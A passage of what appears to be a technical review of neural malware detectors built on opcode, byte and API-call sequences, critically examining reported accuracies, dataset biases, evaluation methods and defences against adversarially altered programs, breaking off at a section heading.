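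These results are partly compatible. A few hundred opcodes may be enough to recognise seven families whose files begin in characteristic ways, but a program whose harmful code comes later would need a longer sequence. The features that separate one collection into classes may also be much simpler than those that separate malware from harmless software in general. Carlin's n-gram detector performed better with longer run-time traces, which suggests that using more of a program helps but does not show that an LSTM can retain the longer sequence.

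Longer sequences also appear to work better for detecting Android malware. In *Malicious code detection in android*, Balikcioglu, Sirlanci and colleagues (2022) trained LSTMs on four units of code: single instructions, basic blocks, methods (Android's equivalent of functions) and classes, which group related methods. They tested two datasets with three disassembly tools. The table gives the accuracy with one of these tools, Apktool. A token in the table is a single element of the disassembled text, such as an opcode or operand.

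| Unit of code | Average tokens, first dataset | Accuracy, first dataset | Accuracy, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 5.5 | 66.8% | 68.7% |
| Basic block | 19 | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| Method | 117 | 87.4% | 83.8% |
| Class | 676 | 88.7% | 86.7% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, but the units also became more complete. A method is a routine that performs a task, whereas 117 tokens cut from an arbitrary place might begin and end in the middle of one. Balikcioglu and colleagues acknowledge that either length or completeness could explain the improvement, and their experiment cannot separate the two. The improvement also slowed. In the first dataset, classes were almost six times as long as methods but improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points.

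### Code beyond the limit

If a model has a length limit, any harmful code beyond that limit has no influence on the verdict. Agrawal and colleagues documented this weakness in detectors for event sequences, where earlier models had processed no more than 200 events. Opcode detectors with a length limit have the same weakness. It can occur without deliberate evasion, but malware authors can also insert opcodes to push the harmful code past the limit.

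Truncation also affects training when it keeps only the ordinary first part of a malicious program, because that sequence is still labelled "malicious". The network may then learn to associate harmless behaviour with malware, which can lead to false alarms.

Agrawal and colleagues addressed both problems by processing the whole sequence in chunks. They adapted a method that Stokes and others had developed for malicious scripts, called Convoluted Partitioning of Long Sequences. It works in four steps:

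1. The detector divides the event sequence into consecutive chunks of equal size.
2. A convolutional network searches each chunk for local patterns, using filters that cover 10 events and move 5 at a time, and max pooling condenses the results.
3. An LSTM processes the condensed chunks in their original order.
4. Max pooling combines the LSTM's states, and two final layers calculate the probability that the file is malicious.

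The method resembles Lu's two-stage LSTM, but it doesn't require function boundaries. It also shortens the sequence that the LSTM processes. If each chunk of 100 events becomes one step, 10,000 events take 100 steps. With a forget gate of 0.99, about 37% of the signal from the first chunk would remain at the end, compared with almost none after 10,000 steps.

The experiment used 634,249 Windows programs, about 75% of them malicious. A modified version of Microsoft's anti-malware engine ran each program in an emulator, which imitates a computer in software, and recorded its API calls. The researchers mapped equivalent calls to a common event, so different ways of creating a file counted as the same event. This gave them 156 event types. They kept one file for each distinct event sequence. They dropped files with fewer than 50 events and sequences that occurred in both malicious and harmless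 programs.

The models were trained on 443,974 files and tested on 126,850. Those with limited input received only 256 events. The table also includes Kolosnjaji's combination of convolution and an LSTM, apparently tested with the same limit.

| Model | Events used | Accuracy | Malware detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, last state | 256 | 88.1% | 68.44% |
| Kolosnjaji's design | 256 | 93.2% | 59.96% |
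| LSTM with max pooling, one layer | 256 | 94.7% | 76.50% |
| LSTM with max pooling, two layers | 256 | 95.1% | 76.27% |
| Chunked model | whole sequence | 95.6% | 83.50% |

The chunked model was only half a percentage point more accurate than the best limited model, but at a false positive rate of 1% it detected seven percentage points more of the malware, or about 6,700 more of the roughly 95,000 malicious files in the test set. Varying the chunk size from 32 to 256 events did not significantly change accuracy, but larger chunks made training faster.

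This is the best direct evidence here that a length limit can hurt detection, but the chunked model differed from the others in both architecture and length. Agrawal and colleagues did not report a chunked model limited to 256 events, which would have separated the two effects. Kolosnjaji's design had a poor detection rate, which suggests that adding convolution alone does not produce the improvement, but that network arranges its layers differently, so the comparison is indirect.

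The study also used API-call events instead of opcodes. A sequence of 256 events may cover much more of a program's activity than 256 opcodes, so the seven-point gain is a poor guide to the gain from longer opcode sequences. The "whole sequence" included only the events recorded before the engine stopped, at a point that depended on the file's earlier behaviour. The recording was therefore still limited, even though the chunked model removed the network's limit on sequence length.

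### Longer inputs in later models

Later research has extended the length mainly for detectors that process raw bytes, where sequences can be far longer than opcode listings. Alam, Raff and colleagues (2024), in *Holographic Global Convolutional Networks for Long-Range Prediction Tasks in Malware Detection*, replaced recurrence with a convolution that spans the entire input. For a sequence of length *T*, its central calculation is

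*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *y*<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>(*n*−*j*) mod *T*</sub>

Here *y*<sub>*j*</sub> represents the byte at position *j*, and the learned weight *w* depends on the distance between the two positions, counted in a circle so that the end joins the beginning. Any byte can affect any position in one step, without passing through thousands of forget gates. A fast Fourier transform, a standard shortcut for such sums, reduces the work from about *T*<sup>2</sup> to *T* log *T*. For 131,072 bytes, that is from 17 billion to about 2 million, ignoring constant factors.

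The network, HGConv, still needs inputs of equal length. Alam and colleagues truncate files that exceed a set limit and pad shorter ones, using a mask to set the padding's embeddings to zero. They tested limits from 256 to 131,072 bytes on EMBER, a collection of 800,000 Windows programs. HGConv was the most accurate and the fastest of the networks they compared, some of which ran out of time or memory as the inputs grew. Its accuracy peaked at 93.56% with a limit of 16,384 bytes, and the researchers saw no benefit in going beyond 131,072.

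They also tested S4, the state-space model that Andam and colleagues had applied to file measurements, on real program sequences. On Microsoft's collection of nine malware families, S4 was 96.44% accurate on raw bytes and 98.66% on disassembled code. HGConv reached 98.86% and 99.63%, and a standard transformer reached 72.68% and 95.60%. Models that update a state step by step can therefore do well on program code, but the comparison didn't include an LSTM.

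Performance on other kinds of long sequences did not predict these results well. SGConv had the best average on Long Range Arena, a widely used benchmark that includes long arithmetic expressions, film reviews and images converted into sequences, but it ranked between third and sixth on the five malware tests. The ability to connect distant elements in text or images may not help much if malware detection depends on different patterns.

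Eljamal and Hendawi found a similarly small benefit from length with their byte-level transformer.

| Bytes from the start of the file | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 98.13% |
| 100,000 | 98.45% |
| 150,000 | 98.35% |
| 200,000 | 98.48% |

Quadrupling the input length raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points. However, Eljamal and Hendawi's accuracy for the 50,000-byte input is 0.22 points higher in their comparison with other detectors (98.35%) than in their length test. Much of the apparent gain from longer inputs could therefore be variation between training runs.

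According to Alam and colleagues, very long inputs do not help because most of the important features are near the beginning of the file. The headers at the start of a PE file hold a lot of information in a small space, but an opcode sequence omits them and may begin with start-up code. The first few thousand bytes of a file may therefore be much more informative than the first few thousand opcodes.

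## What the reported accuracies show

Published accuracies for opcode-based LSTM detectors range from almost perfect to little better than guessing. Three studies illustrate this range, each using opcodes from disassembled Windows programs to separate malicious files from harmless ones.

| Study | Malicious files | Harmless files | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | 969 | 123 | AUC 0.99, accuracy 97.87% |
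| de Andrade and colleagues (FORENSICS) | 13,719 | 13,719 | accuracy 99.91% |
| Sewak and colleagues, 2020 | 11,084 before cleaning | 2,819 before cleaning | accuracy 57.81% |

The networks differ, but so do the files, and an accuracy figure depends on both.

### A test with 37 harmless files

Lu's malware includes 442 backdoors, which give an outsider access to a machine, and 248 adware programs. The rest are worms, downloaders and trojans. A detector that labeled every file in the collection malicious would be right 969 times out of 1,092, or 88.7% of the time. The 97.87% accuracy is about nine percentage points higher.

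Lu set aside a random 30% of the files for testing, about 291 malicious and 37 harmless ones. An accuracy of 97.87% corresponds to seven errors, but Lu does not say how many were false alarms. If all seven were missed malware, the detector caught 97.6% of the malicious files and raised no false alarms. If all seven were false alarms, it wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless files, which is too many for most users to accept.

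Balanced accuracy, which *KiloGrams* (2019) uses to compare malware collections, shows this difference. It averages the accuracies on the two classes, so a detector that flags every program as malicious scores 50%. Lu's seven errors would give a balanced accuracy of 98.8% in the first case and 90.5% in the second.

The AUC of 0.99 measures ranking, so it does not have the same problem, but it still depends on only 37 harmless test programs. Pairing each of them with each of the 291 malicious ones gives 10,767 pairs, and an AUC of 0.99 means that the harmless program scored higher in about 108 of them. A single harmless program that scored higher than 108 malicious ones could account for all of these errors.

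Thirty-seven harmless files are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector with a true false positive rate of *p* would raise no false alarms on them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>37</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is 7.8%. Even a test with no false alarms could therefore not rule out a rate of 7% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless files without a false alarm.

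Jureček and Kozák also remark on the size of Lu's collection in *Representation of PE Files using LSTM Networks*. They used 30,154 files in their own work and applied LSTMs to header data and other file features instead of opcodes.

Lu's two classes may also differ in how the listings were made. Microsoft supplied part of the malware as finished IDA Pro listings, while Lu disassembled the harmless programs. Different versions or settings of IDA Pro could cause opcode differences unrelated to malice. Lu does not report checking for this.

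### Twenty-five errors in 27,438 files

FORENSICS does not have the problem of small numbers. De Andrade and colleagues report these results:

| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 13,696 | 23 |
| Harmless files | 2 | 13,717 |

The true positive rate is 99.83%, and the false positive rate is 0.015%, far below the 0.1% to 1% that most studies aim for. With so many files, the result cannot be due to chance.

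The totals match the whole balanced collection, so the test apparently included the files used to develop the detector. De Andrade and colleagues trained each of the two networks on opcodes from 100 files and used another 20 for validation. They say that the training, validation and test sets did not overlap, which is hard to reconcile with the totals. Any overlap would barely affect the accuracy, because it involves at most 240 files. With 25 errors among the remaining 27,198 files, the accuracy would still be 99.91%.

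If training on 100 malicious and 100 benign files is enough to classify 27,000 others almost perfectly, the two groups must differ in some way that is easy to learn. That difference could be malicious behaviour, but it could also come from how the researchers assembled the collection.

The malware came from VirusShare, a large public repository, and the harmless programs from a separate dataset published by the website Practical Security Analytics. The two groups may differ in age, compiler or type of software. FORENSICS classifies a file by its first 360 opcodes, which often include the compiler's start-up code or an unpacking routine, so it could easily learn such differences.

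The malware is also less varied than the number of files suggests. Two of its seven families, Vundo and Koutodoor, account for 70% of the files. De Andrade and colleagues removed duplicate files and repeated opcode sequences but do not report how many different 360-opcode openings remained. If thousands of Koutodoor files begin in nearly the same way, classifying them all correctly shows little more than classifying one of them correctly.

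The additional test on 238 "zero-day" files partly addresses this concern. The files come from families other than the seven in the main test, and FORENSICS flagged every one. "Zero-day" here means new to FORENSICS, whereas the term normally refers to threats that defenders do not yet know about. The published examples include Conficker, Stuxnet and WannaCry, which had been famous for years.

The test therefore suggests that the detector can recognise unfamiliar malware, but the set contained no harmless programs, so it could not measure false alarms. The two false alarms in the main test were on harmless programs from the same source as the training files. Testing FORENSICS on a few thousand harmless programs from other sources would show whether it has learned to detect malware or to distinguish between the two collections.

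### Nine LSTMs that barely learned

Sewak and colleagues obtained very different results in 2020, when they trained nine LSTMs with one to four layers and got accuracies from 42.18% to 57.81%. As in their later experiment, the losses were close to 0.693, the value for guessing. Six of the nine losses were above that value.

Even the best accuracy may be a product of chance. Five of the nine figures equal a whole number of correct files in a single training batch:

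| Batch size | Reported accuracy | Matching count |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.18% | 54 of 128 |
| 32 | 56.25% | 18 of 32 |
| 32 | 53.12% | 17 of 32 |
| 128 | 56.25% | 72 of 128 |
| 64 | 57.81% | 37 of 64 |

All five accuracies are multiples of 1/64. An arbitrary percentage with two decimals would match such a multiple less than 2% of the time. The most likely explanation is that each accuracy came from a single batch, although Sewak and colleagues do not say so and the other four figures do not fit the pattern. If the best network was tested on 64 files, half of them malicious, random guessing would do at least as well about 13% of the time. Its score is also the highest of nine, so it is weak evidence that any of the networks had learned something.

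The paper is also unclear about how many files the experiments used. One passage gives 8,116 malicious and 1,139 harmless files after cleaning, and another gives 11,000 and 2,800.

### Opcode counts on the same malware

The low scores are surprising because simpler methods had done very well on the same malware. In *An investigation of a deep learning based malware detection system*, Sewak, Sahay and Rathore (2018) counted how often each of about 1,600 opcodes occurred in a file. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, reduced the counts to 32 numbers. A four-layer feed-forward network then classified the files with 99.21% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.19%.

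Rathore, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) improved on this in *Malware Detection using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It reached 99.78% accuracy using opcode counts and outperformed every neural network they tried. They suggest that deep learning may be overkill for this collection.

These scores are probably too high. The 2018 test included 3,635 harmless examples, but the researchers had only 2,819 harmless files, so at least 816 of the examples were artificial. They had balanced the classes with ADASYN, which creates new examples by blending the counts of similar files. If the test set was a random third of the enlarged data, roughly 2,700 of its harmless examples were artificial.

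A blend of two harmless files is likely to be easier to classify than a new program, especially if the originals were in the training set. The false positive rate of 0.19% is therefore a poor guide to the rate on real software. Rathore and colleagues also used ADASYN, apparently before splitting the data as well. They took their harmless programs from Windows installations, which creates another problem, discussed below.

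But artificial examples cannot explain the whole gap. The 2018 network also identified 98.61% of the malicious test files, none of which were artificial. An earlier random forest by Sahay and Sharma (2016) reached 97.95% on malware from the same project. Opcode counts clearly separate the two classes in this collection, though the differences they pick up may not be related to malicious behavior.

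### Poor training or a limit of the method

Sewak and colleagues conclude that, on this collection, LSTMs trained on opcode sequences cannot outperform networks that use opcode counts. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that the LSTMs they trained failed to learn.

Opcode counts can be computed from an opcode sequence. If counts are enough for an accuracy near 98%, the sequences of the same files must therefore contain enough information too, unless truncation removes it. Likewise, if harmless programs have a distinctive mix of opcodes because of where they came from, an LSTM could also have used that misleading clue.

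In the 2021 study by Sewak and colleagues, the sample LSTM scored 51.17% on both the training files and the test files. If it had memorised the training files, its training score would have been high. A network that scores poorly on both has not found any useful pattern, which usually indicates a problem with the training process or the network's settings.

Several differences put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. They made 5 to 10 passes through the data, compared with 120 for the count networks. They also had far fewer examples, because the researchers balanced the classes by removing malware instead of adding artificial harmless files. Five of the nine LSTMs used the sigmoid function where an LSTM normally uses tanh. They averaged 50.0% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for the other four. Other settings also differed, so the sigmoid function may not be the cause of the gap.

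Sewak and colleagues say they stopped training once the networks had converged, so more training might not have helped. They fed the LSTMs sequences of up to tens of thousands of opcodes. In sequences that long, early signals fade and much of the input can be padding. The detectors that succeeded, including Lu's and FORENSICS, break the program into functions or use only a short part of it. Opcode sequences contain useful information, but a plain LSTM that reads a whole program in one pass seems to be a poor design.

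A fair test of whether opcode order adds much to opcode counts would use the same real files for both methods. The run-time experiment by Parildi and colleagues came close to this, and order added about three percentage points. By contrast, Dang's plain LSTM did worse at family classification than a network without recurrent memory.

### Learning where a file came from

The high scores for FORENSICS and for opcode counts may both reflect source bias, in which a classifier learns to recognise where its training files came from. Malware is easy to collect because it spreads by itself and is available from repositories, but a representative sample of harmless software is harder to obtain. Raff and Nicholas report that most researchers copy their harmless programs from a Windows installation.

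These benign programs share much of their code and come largely from Microsoft, so a classifier can do well by learning to recognise Microsoft software and calling everything else malicious. Some models have searched for the text "Microsoft Windows". Raff and Nicholas find this problem in almost all the papers they review, apart from those by companies with private collections.

In *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016) examined what classifiers learn from runs of bytes. Later work used the same files to test for source bias. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) describes two test sets. In the first, the harmless files came from a clean copy of Windows with some common applications, and the malware came from VirusShare. In the second, an anti-virus company supplied both classes, choosing files meant to represent those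 on real machines. The first set is a harder test for a model trained on the company's files because it shares fewer biases with those files.

*Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (2017) reports such a test of byte n-gram classifiers. With the longer n-grams, accuracy on files from the other source only fell as the model fitted its training data more closely.

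The drop can be very large. Malformer's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 68.2% on programs from other sources.

An opcode detector cannot search for the word "Microsoft", but it can learn the instruction patterns a compiler produces. Raff and Nicholas note that bias from the source of the files is strong enough to mislead models that receive only part of the information in a file. Lu's harmless files include system programs, and those of Sewak and colleagues came from Windows systems and Cygwin, so this bias could have raised the scores in Lu's study and in the experiments with opcode counts.

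Rankings of published accuracies are unreliable because the figures come from different collections of files, some with only a few hundred. De Andrade and colleagues conclude that their system, FORENSICS, is better by comparing its 99.91% accuracy with results from nine other papers, which range from 88.36% to 99%. A fair comparison would require running the methods on the same files.

The way files are labelled can also make a test easier. Researchers often submit files to VirusTotal, which scans them with dozens of anti-virus products. A common rule labels a file malicious if more than 30% of the products flag it, labels it harmless if none do, and drops the rest. Raff and Nicholas point out that the dropped files are the most difficult and important cases, so removing them inflates the measured accuracy.

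### Variants on both sides of the split

A test is also too easy if the test files duplicate or closely resemble the training files. Duplicates are common. De Andrade and colleagues began with 20,371 malicious files and removed about a third as duplicates. In the Startpage family, 61% of the files were duplicates.

Removing exact copies leaves near-duplicates, which differ in a few bytes but are otherwise the same program. The Malicia collection used by Sewak and colleagues probably contains many of them. According to Rathore and colleagues, its collectors downloaded the files over 11 months from more than 500 servers that infected visitors' computers, and most of the malware was repacked about 5.4 times a day to avoid detection by signatures.

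At that rate, one program could appear in 54 versions over ten days. If the collectors had saved them all, a random split that used two thirds of the files for training would put about 36 versions in the training set and 18 in the test set. Learning to recognise this one program would then count as 18 correct detections.

Even without near-duplicates, a random split normally puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets. Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) treat this as a leak of information from training to testing and propose splits that keep families apart. Variants of known families make up much of what a detector encounters, so a test should include them, but measuring how the detector handles new families requires a test that keeps families separate.

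### Training on the past and testing on the future

A detector in use has to classify files that appeared after its training ended. A random split does not reproduce this condition, because some of the training files are newer than the test files. The detector can learn about a new family or packing method from later files, and its correct classifications of earlier examples then count towards its reported accuracy. A time-ordered split avoids this by training on files from before a chosen date and testing on files from after it.

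The difference matters because programs change over time, which researchers call concept drift. Malware changes fastest because its writers are trying to avoid detection. Raff and Nicholas cite a four-year study of malicious websites in which most exploits (techniques for attacking particular software flaws) were used only briefly. Harmless programs also change as developers adopt new compilers and libraries. New compilers are a particular concern for opcode detectors because they change the opcodes.

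In Karbab's time-ordered test, AsmRAG's F1 score fell by 1.7 points over the test period, compared with 4.3 points for the simpler classifier. Detectors can therefore age at different rates, and a random split would hide the difference.

*KiloGrams* covers a longer time gap, with training on two million Windows programs, mainly from 2014 and 2015, and testing on files two to three years newer. For smaller projects, the *BODMAS Malware Dataset* provides dated samples from August 2019 to September 2020, with 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless files.

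Lu used a random split, and neither de Andrade and colleagues nor Sewak and colleagues reported a time-ordered test, so their results do not show how long such detectors would stay accurate or how often they would need retraining.

### A more demanding benchmark

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that addresses many of these problems. It contains more than 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Files from the first 52 weeks form the training set, and files from the next 12 weeks form the test set. Each week has equal numbers of malicious and harmless files.

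Within each week, the researchers removed near-duplicates by discarding any file within a distance of 30 of one they had already chosen, as measured by the similarity measure TLSH. They did not compare files from different weeks, so a variant of a training file can still appear in the test set, much as it would in practice.

The benchmark's labels were also checked again after some time. A file counts as harmless only if no anti-virus product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and as malicious only if at least five unrelated products flagged it. Files that met neither condition were discarded, so the benchmark still leaves out some of the hardest cases.

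Joyce and colleagues added a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal had detected at first. They also picked out 2,709 test files from 75 families absent from the training data.

Their classifier uses decision trees and general file features, such as headers, text strings and byte frequencies. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 94.48% of the malware in the ordinary test set. The next table adds the precision-recall AUC, which summarises the trade-off between the share of malware detected and the share of alarms that are correct. Random guessing would give an AUC equal to the proportion of malicious files.

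| Malicious files in the test | Number | ROC AUC | Precision-recall AUC | Random guessing, precision-recall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.9969 | 0.9971 | 0.50 |
| New families | 2,709 | not reported | 0.8992 | 0.009 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.9542 | 0.5722 | 0.02 |

All three tests used the same 303,000 harmless files, but malware made up a much smaller share of the second and third. That alone lowers the precision-recall AUC, so the drop from 0.9971 to 0.8992 exaggerates how much harder the new families were to detect. The ROC AUC does not depend on the proportion of malware. It shows that the classifier ranked a malicious file below a harmless one in 0.3% of pairs in the ordinary test and 4.6% in the challenge test, about 15 times as often.

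The challenge set shows that a classifier with an ordinary score of 0.9969, similar to those on earlier benchmarks, can still have serious trouble with malware that evades other products. An opcode detector with an accuracy of 99.91% on seven families could have the same weakness.

Joyce and colleagues did not test an opcode network, so their results do not show how an LSTM would compare. They could not publish the programs, but they provide file hashes and code to download the programs from VirusTotal. Researchers with VirusTotal access could disassemble the same files and run the comparison.

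### How many alarms would be right

Most of these tests use roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, but malware is much rarer on an ordinary computer. Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million files, it will flag 950 of the 1,000 malicious ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its 10,940 alarms will be correct.

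In general, if *π* is the proportion of malicious files, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*π* *T* / (*π* *T* + (1 − *π*) *F*)

The table applies this formula to the example and to two of the published results.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Alarms right, half of files malicious | Alarms right, 1 in 100 malicious | Alarms right, 1 in 1,000 malicious |
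|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 95% | 1% | 99% | 49% | 9% |
| Opcode counts, 2018 | 98.61% | 0.19% | 99.8% | 84% | 34% |
| FORENSICS | 99.83% | 0.015% | 99.99% | 99% | 87% |

All three look excellent on balanced data, but when malware is rare, the false positive rate largely determines whether the detector is useful. The example is realistic, since the EMBER2024 classifier had almost the same rates.

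FORENSICS does best, but its false positive rate is calculated from only two false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.002% to 0.05%. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, the share of alarms that are correct could be anywhere from about 65% to 98%. These ranges account only for chance. The share would be lower if harmless programs from another source caused more false alarms, and at a false positive rate of 1% it would again be about 9%.

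None of the opcode studies discussed here reports using an LSTM detector in a commercial product or on a stream of new files. In 2020, Raff and Nicholas described anti-virus products as relying mainly on signatures. Joyce and colleagues say that the products on VirusTotal combine signatures, rules of thumb and machine learning, but do not mention opcode LSTMs. Companies may use such detectors without publishing the details, so the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that nobody uses them.

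De Andrade and colleagues recommend FORENSICS for devices with little computing power because it is fast. They measured its speed on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics card, using a version of the LSTM optimised for such cards. Its speed on a small device remains to be tested.

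## Deliberately changed opcodes and the defences

Most of the accuracies above were measured on programs whose authors had no particular detector in mind. An author who knows that a detector reads opcodes can change them to create an adversarial example, which is an input changed so that a classifier gets it wrong.

Opcodes are a weak basis for classifying a program because many different instruction sequences can do the same work. Compilers already choose among these sequences, and malware authors can do so deliberately to change a program's opcodes. Defenders document three broad kinds of change: adding, substituting and reordering instructions. The program behaves as before, but the detector receives different input. Reordering can change the sequence, which a recurrent network relies on, even when the opcode counts stay the same.

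Recording opcodes at run time helps less against deliberately changed opcodes than against packing, because a rewritten program executes the rewritten instructions and its trace changes too. In *Malicious Code Detection*, Acarturk and colleagues argue that their LSTM is robust to obfuscation, partly because neural networks adapt to changes in data. Only a test on altered programs could show whether the network still detects them.

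### Changing the features or changing the program

*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) measures robustness as the change in a detector's accuracy when files are altered. It compares how often the verdict *C*(*x*) on a file *x* is correct with how often the verdict *C*(φ(*x*)) on the altered file φ(*x*) is correct. Because the drop matters more than the starting accuracy, the method can compare detectors trained on different collections. The researchers tested four commercial anti-virus products and two machine-learning models that read raw bytes. The models could be more robust than the products to modified versions of known malware, but the researchers warn that the models may adapt more slowly to very new methods.

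Some of these tests kept every altered program working, while another could break the programs it altered. A feature-space test is even further from real programs, because it changes the numbers that a model receives and produces no program.

Failing a feature-space test shows that small changes to a model's input can change its classification, but there may be no working program that produces that input. A failure on a working program is direct evidence of a weakness, though only for the kind of change tested. Passing a limited number of trials proves little in either case. A mathematical proof that the model withstands every change to the features up to some limit is stronger evidence, because it also covers every working program within that limit.

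The type of feature also matters. A measurement such as processor load can rise by a hundredth, but no opcode is halfway between mov and push. Fleshman and colleagues make the same point about bytes, since the model treats any change in a byte's value as equally large.

### Tests on an LSTM and on opcodes

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues ran a feature-space test on an LSTM that Bena (2024) describes as the team's own lightweight malware detector. Its input is six measurements of a whole Windows machine, not a program's opcodes. The measurements are processor load, memory use, bytes written to and read from the disk, and bytes received and sent over the network. They are taken every six seconds during the minute in which a program runs, which gives a sequence of ten steps.

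The detector was 99.75% accurate on unaltered data. Bena and colleagues then changed the numbers for the first 100 malicious items in the test set by various amounts. In the worst cases, the LSTM classified all 100 as harmless. They call the model highly vulnerable, but caution that they changed only the extracted features and that doing the same with real malware might be harder. To do so, malware would have to shape the activity of the entire machine. Roughly nine tenths of the data were also synthetic, generated from about 10,000 real recordings, so many of the 100 items may not correspond to any program that ever ran.

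The result shows that an LSTM can be very accurate on ordinary inputs yet have no resistance to small changes in them. It applies to opcode LSTMs only by an imperfect analogy. Opcodes can't change by small amounts, which makes them harder to adjust, but a malware author controls the program's instructions much more directly than the load on someone else's computer.

*Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2019) reports a closer test, which classified altered program files by their opcodes. It used a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each feature as separate evidence, trained on equal numbers of harmless programs and unaltered malware. When altered versions replaced the malware in the test set, average detection accuracy over 1,000 experiments fell. This is direct evidence that opcode statistics learned from original programs carry over poorly to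 altered ones. An LSTM also uses the order of opcodes, which could help or add another source of error.

### Five defences

The table shows the main experiment for each defence. None of these experiments tested an LSTM that reads opcodes, so the results apply to such detectors only by analogy, and some analogies are closer than others.

| Defence | What the model reads | Model | What the test changed |
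|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered samples | raw bytes | neural network for file types | bytes |
| Reducing code to a standard form | opcode counts | feed-forward network | opcode counts |
| Random deletion with a certificate | raw bytes, deleted singly or by instruction | convolutional network | bytes |
| Learning units of behaviour | Android API calls and Linux system calls | transformer | recorded call sequences |
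| Combining evidence | opcodes and other file features, then processor activity | decision trees, then an LSTM | programs |

### Training on altered samples

Adversarial training adds altered samples to the training set with their correct labels, so that the classifier learns to recognise them. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), adding altered Windows programs in this way consistently reduced evasion rates on both datasets. The researchers acknowledge that many of their altered programs fool only the less robust classifiers. Training on these programs may therefore prepare a classifier poorly for more difficult ones.

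Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on unaltered files. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports this effect in Magika, a network that identifies file types. Without adversarial training, Magika was 99% accurate on unaltered files. Training it to withstand changes to 10 bytes lowered this to 97%, or 20,000 more errors per million files, and training for 15 bytes lowered it to less than 90%. The trained network resisted changes to five bytes better than before, but larger changes still caused it to misidentify files.

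Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on unaltered files. *RoMA* (2025) applies it to malware attribution, the task of identifying who is behind a piece of malware. Its byte-based model was more robust than its competitors and also more accurate on unaltered files.

A more basic limitation is that training may protect a detector only against the kind of change used in that training. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests this with detectors that are regularly updated as software changes. The researchers trained some versions against small numerical changes to the model's input and others against a different kind of alteration, then tested each group against the other kind. Versions trained against the other alteration had no protection from numerical changes. Training against numerical changes did not consistently help in the reverse case, and training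 against larger numerical changes was not reliably better than training against smaller ones.

This result suggests that an opcode LSTM trained on programs with added instructions might still fail on programs with reordered instructions. It is also a reason not to use feature-space samples as an easier substitute for altered programs.

Some defences add a second model that looks for signs of tampering. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) compares several of them under the easiest condition for the defender, where the attacker does not know the second model exists. With the main classifier alone, every altered sample eventually evaded detection, whichever defence was used. When the second model's warnings also counted, the results varied widely, and the best system included adversarial training. The researchers consider such tests necessary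 but insufficient, since a real attacker may know about the defence and try to evade both models.

### Reducing code to a standard form

A defender can try to remove the variation before classification instead of training the classifier on every variant. Code normalisation does this by rewriting each program in a standard form. Programs that do the same work with different instructions should then give the same opcode sequence, just as 2/4 and 3/6 both reduce to 1/2.

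No procedure always finds a program's simplest form. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) explains that normalisation can't remove every disguise. For example, a branch may depend on a condition that always has the same outcome, even though this isn't obvious from the listing. Identifying such conditions is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. A practical normaliser therefore removes some variations and leaves others.

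In *DRLDO*, Sewak, Sahay and Rathore (2021) tried to learn how to undo the opcode changes. They kept the feed-forward network from their 2018 study of opcode counts unchanged as the classifier and placed a second program, DRLDO, in front of it. DRLDO receives the counts of 1,612 opcodes and lowers one count by one at each step. It learns by trial and error from a reward equal to the classifier's estimated probability that the file is malicious minus 0.75, with a large bonus when that probability becomes very high.

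Sewak and colleagues trained DRLDO on altered counts that the classifier had classified as harmless, with a probability of malice below 0.5. After about 2,000 attempts, the average probability had risen to about 0.6, above the threshold for a "malicious" verdict. The corrected counts correlated at 0.99 or higher with the original malware's counts, which DRLDO had never received. They take this as evidence that DRLDO had learned to undo the changes.

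The evidence for a useful defence is weaker than these figures suggest. An average of 0.6 is below the 0.75 at which the reward becomes positive. The published figures come from the training run, so they do not measure how well DRLDO would handle malware it had not trained on. A few very common opcodes can also dominate the correlation between two lists of counts, so the counts of rare opcodes can be wrong even when the correlation is 0.99.

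False alarms are a greater concern, since DRLDO is rewarded for making its input look malicious. Sewak and colleagues suggest running it on every incoming file, but they report no false positive rate for harmless files that have passed through it. How much it reduces accuracy on ordinary files is therefore unknown.

The test took place entirely in feature space, because another program had produced the altered counts directly. DRLDO also discards opcode order, so an LSTM could not use its output. Of the studies described here, it comes closest to normalising opcodes for a neural detector, but it does not show whether a normaliser could restore an opcode sequence. Agrawal's team used a simpler method for API calls, mapping equivalent calls to a common event. A similar mapping for opcodes would have to handle groups of instructions that are equivalent only in certain contexts.

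### Random deletion with a certificate

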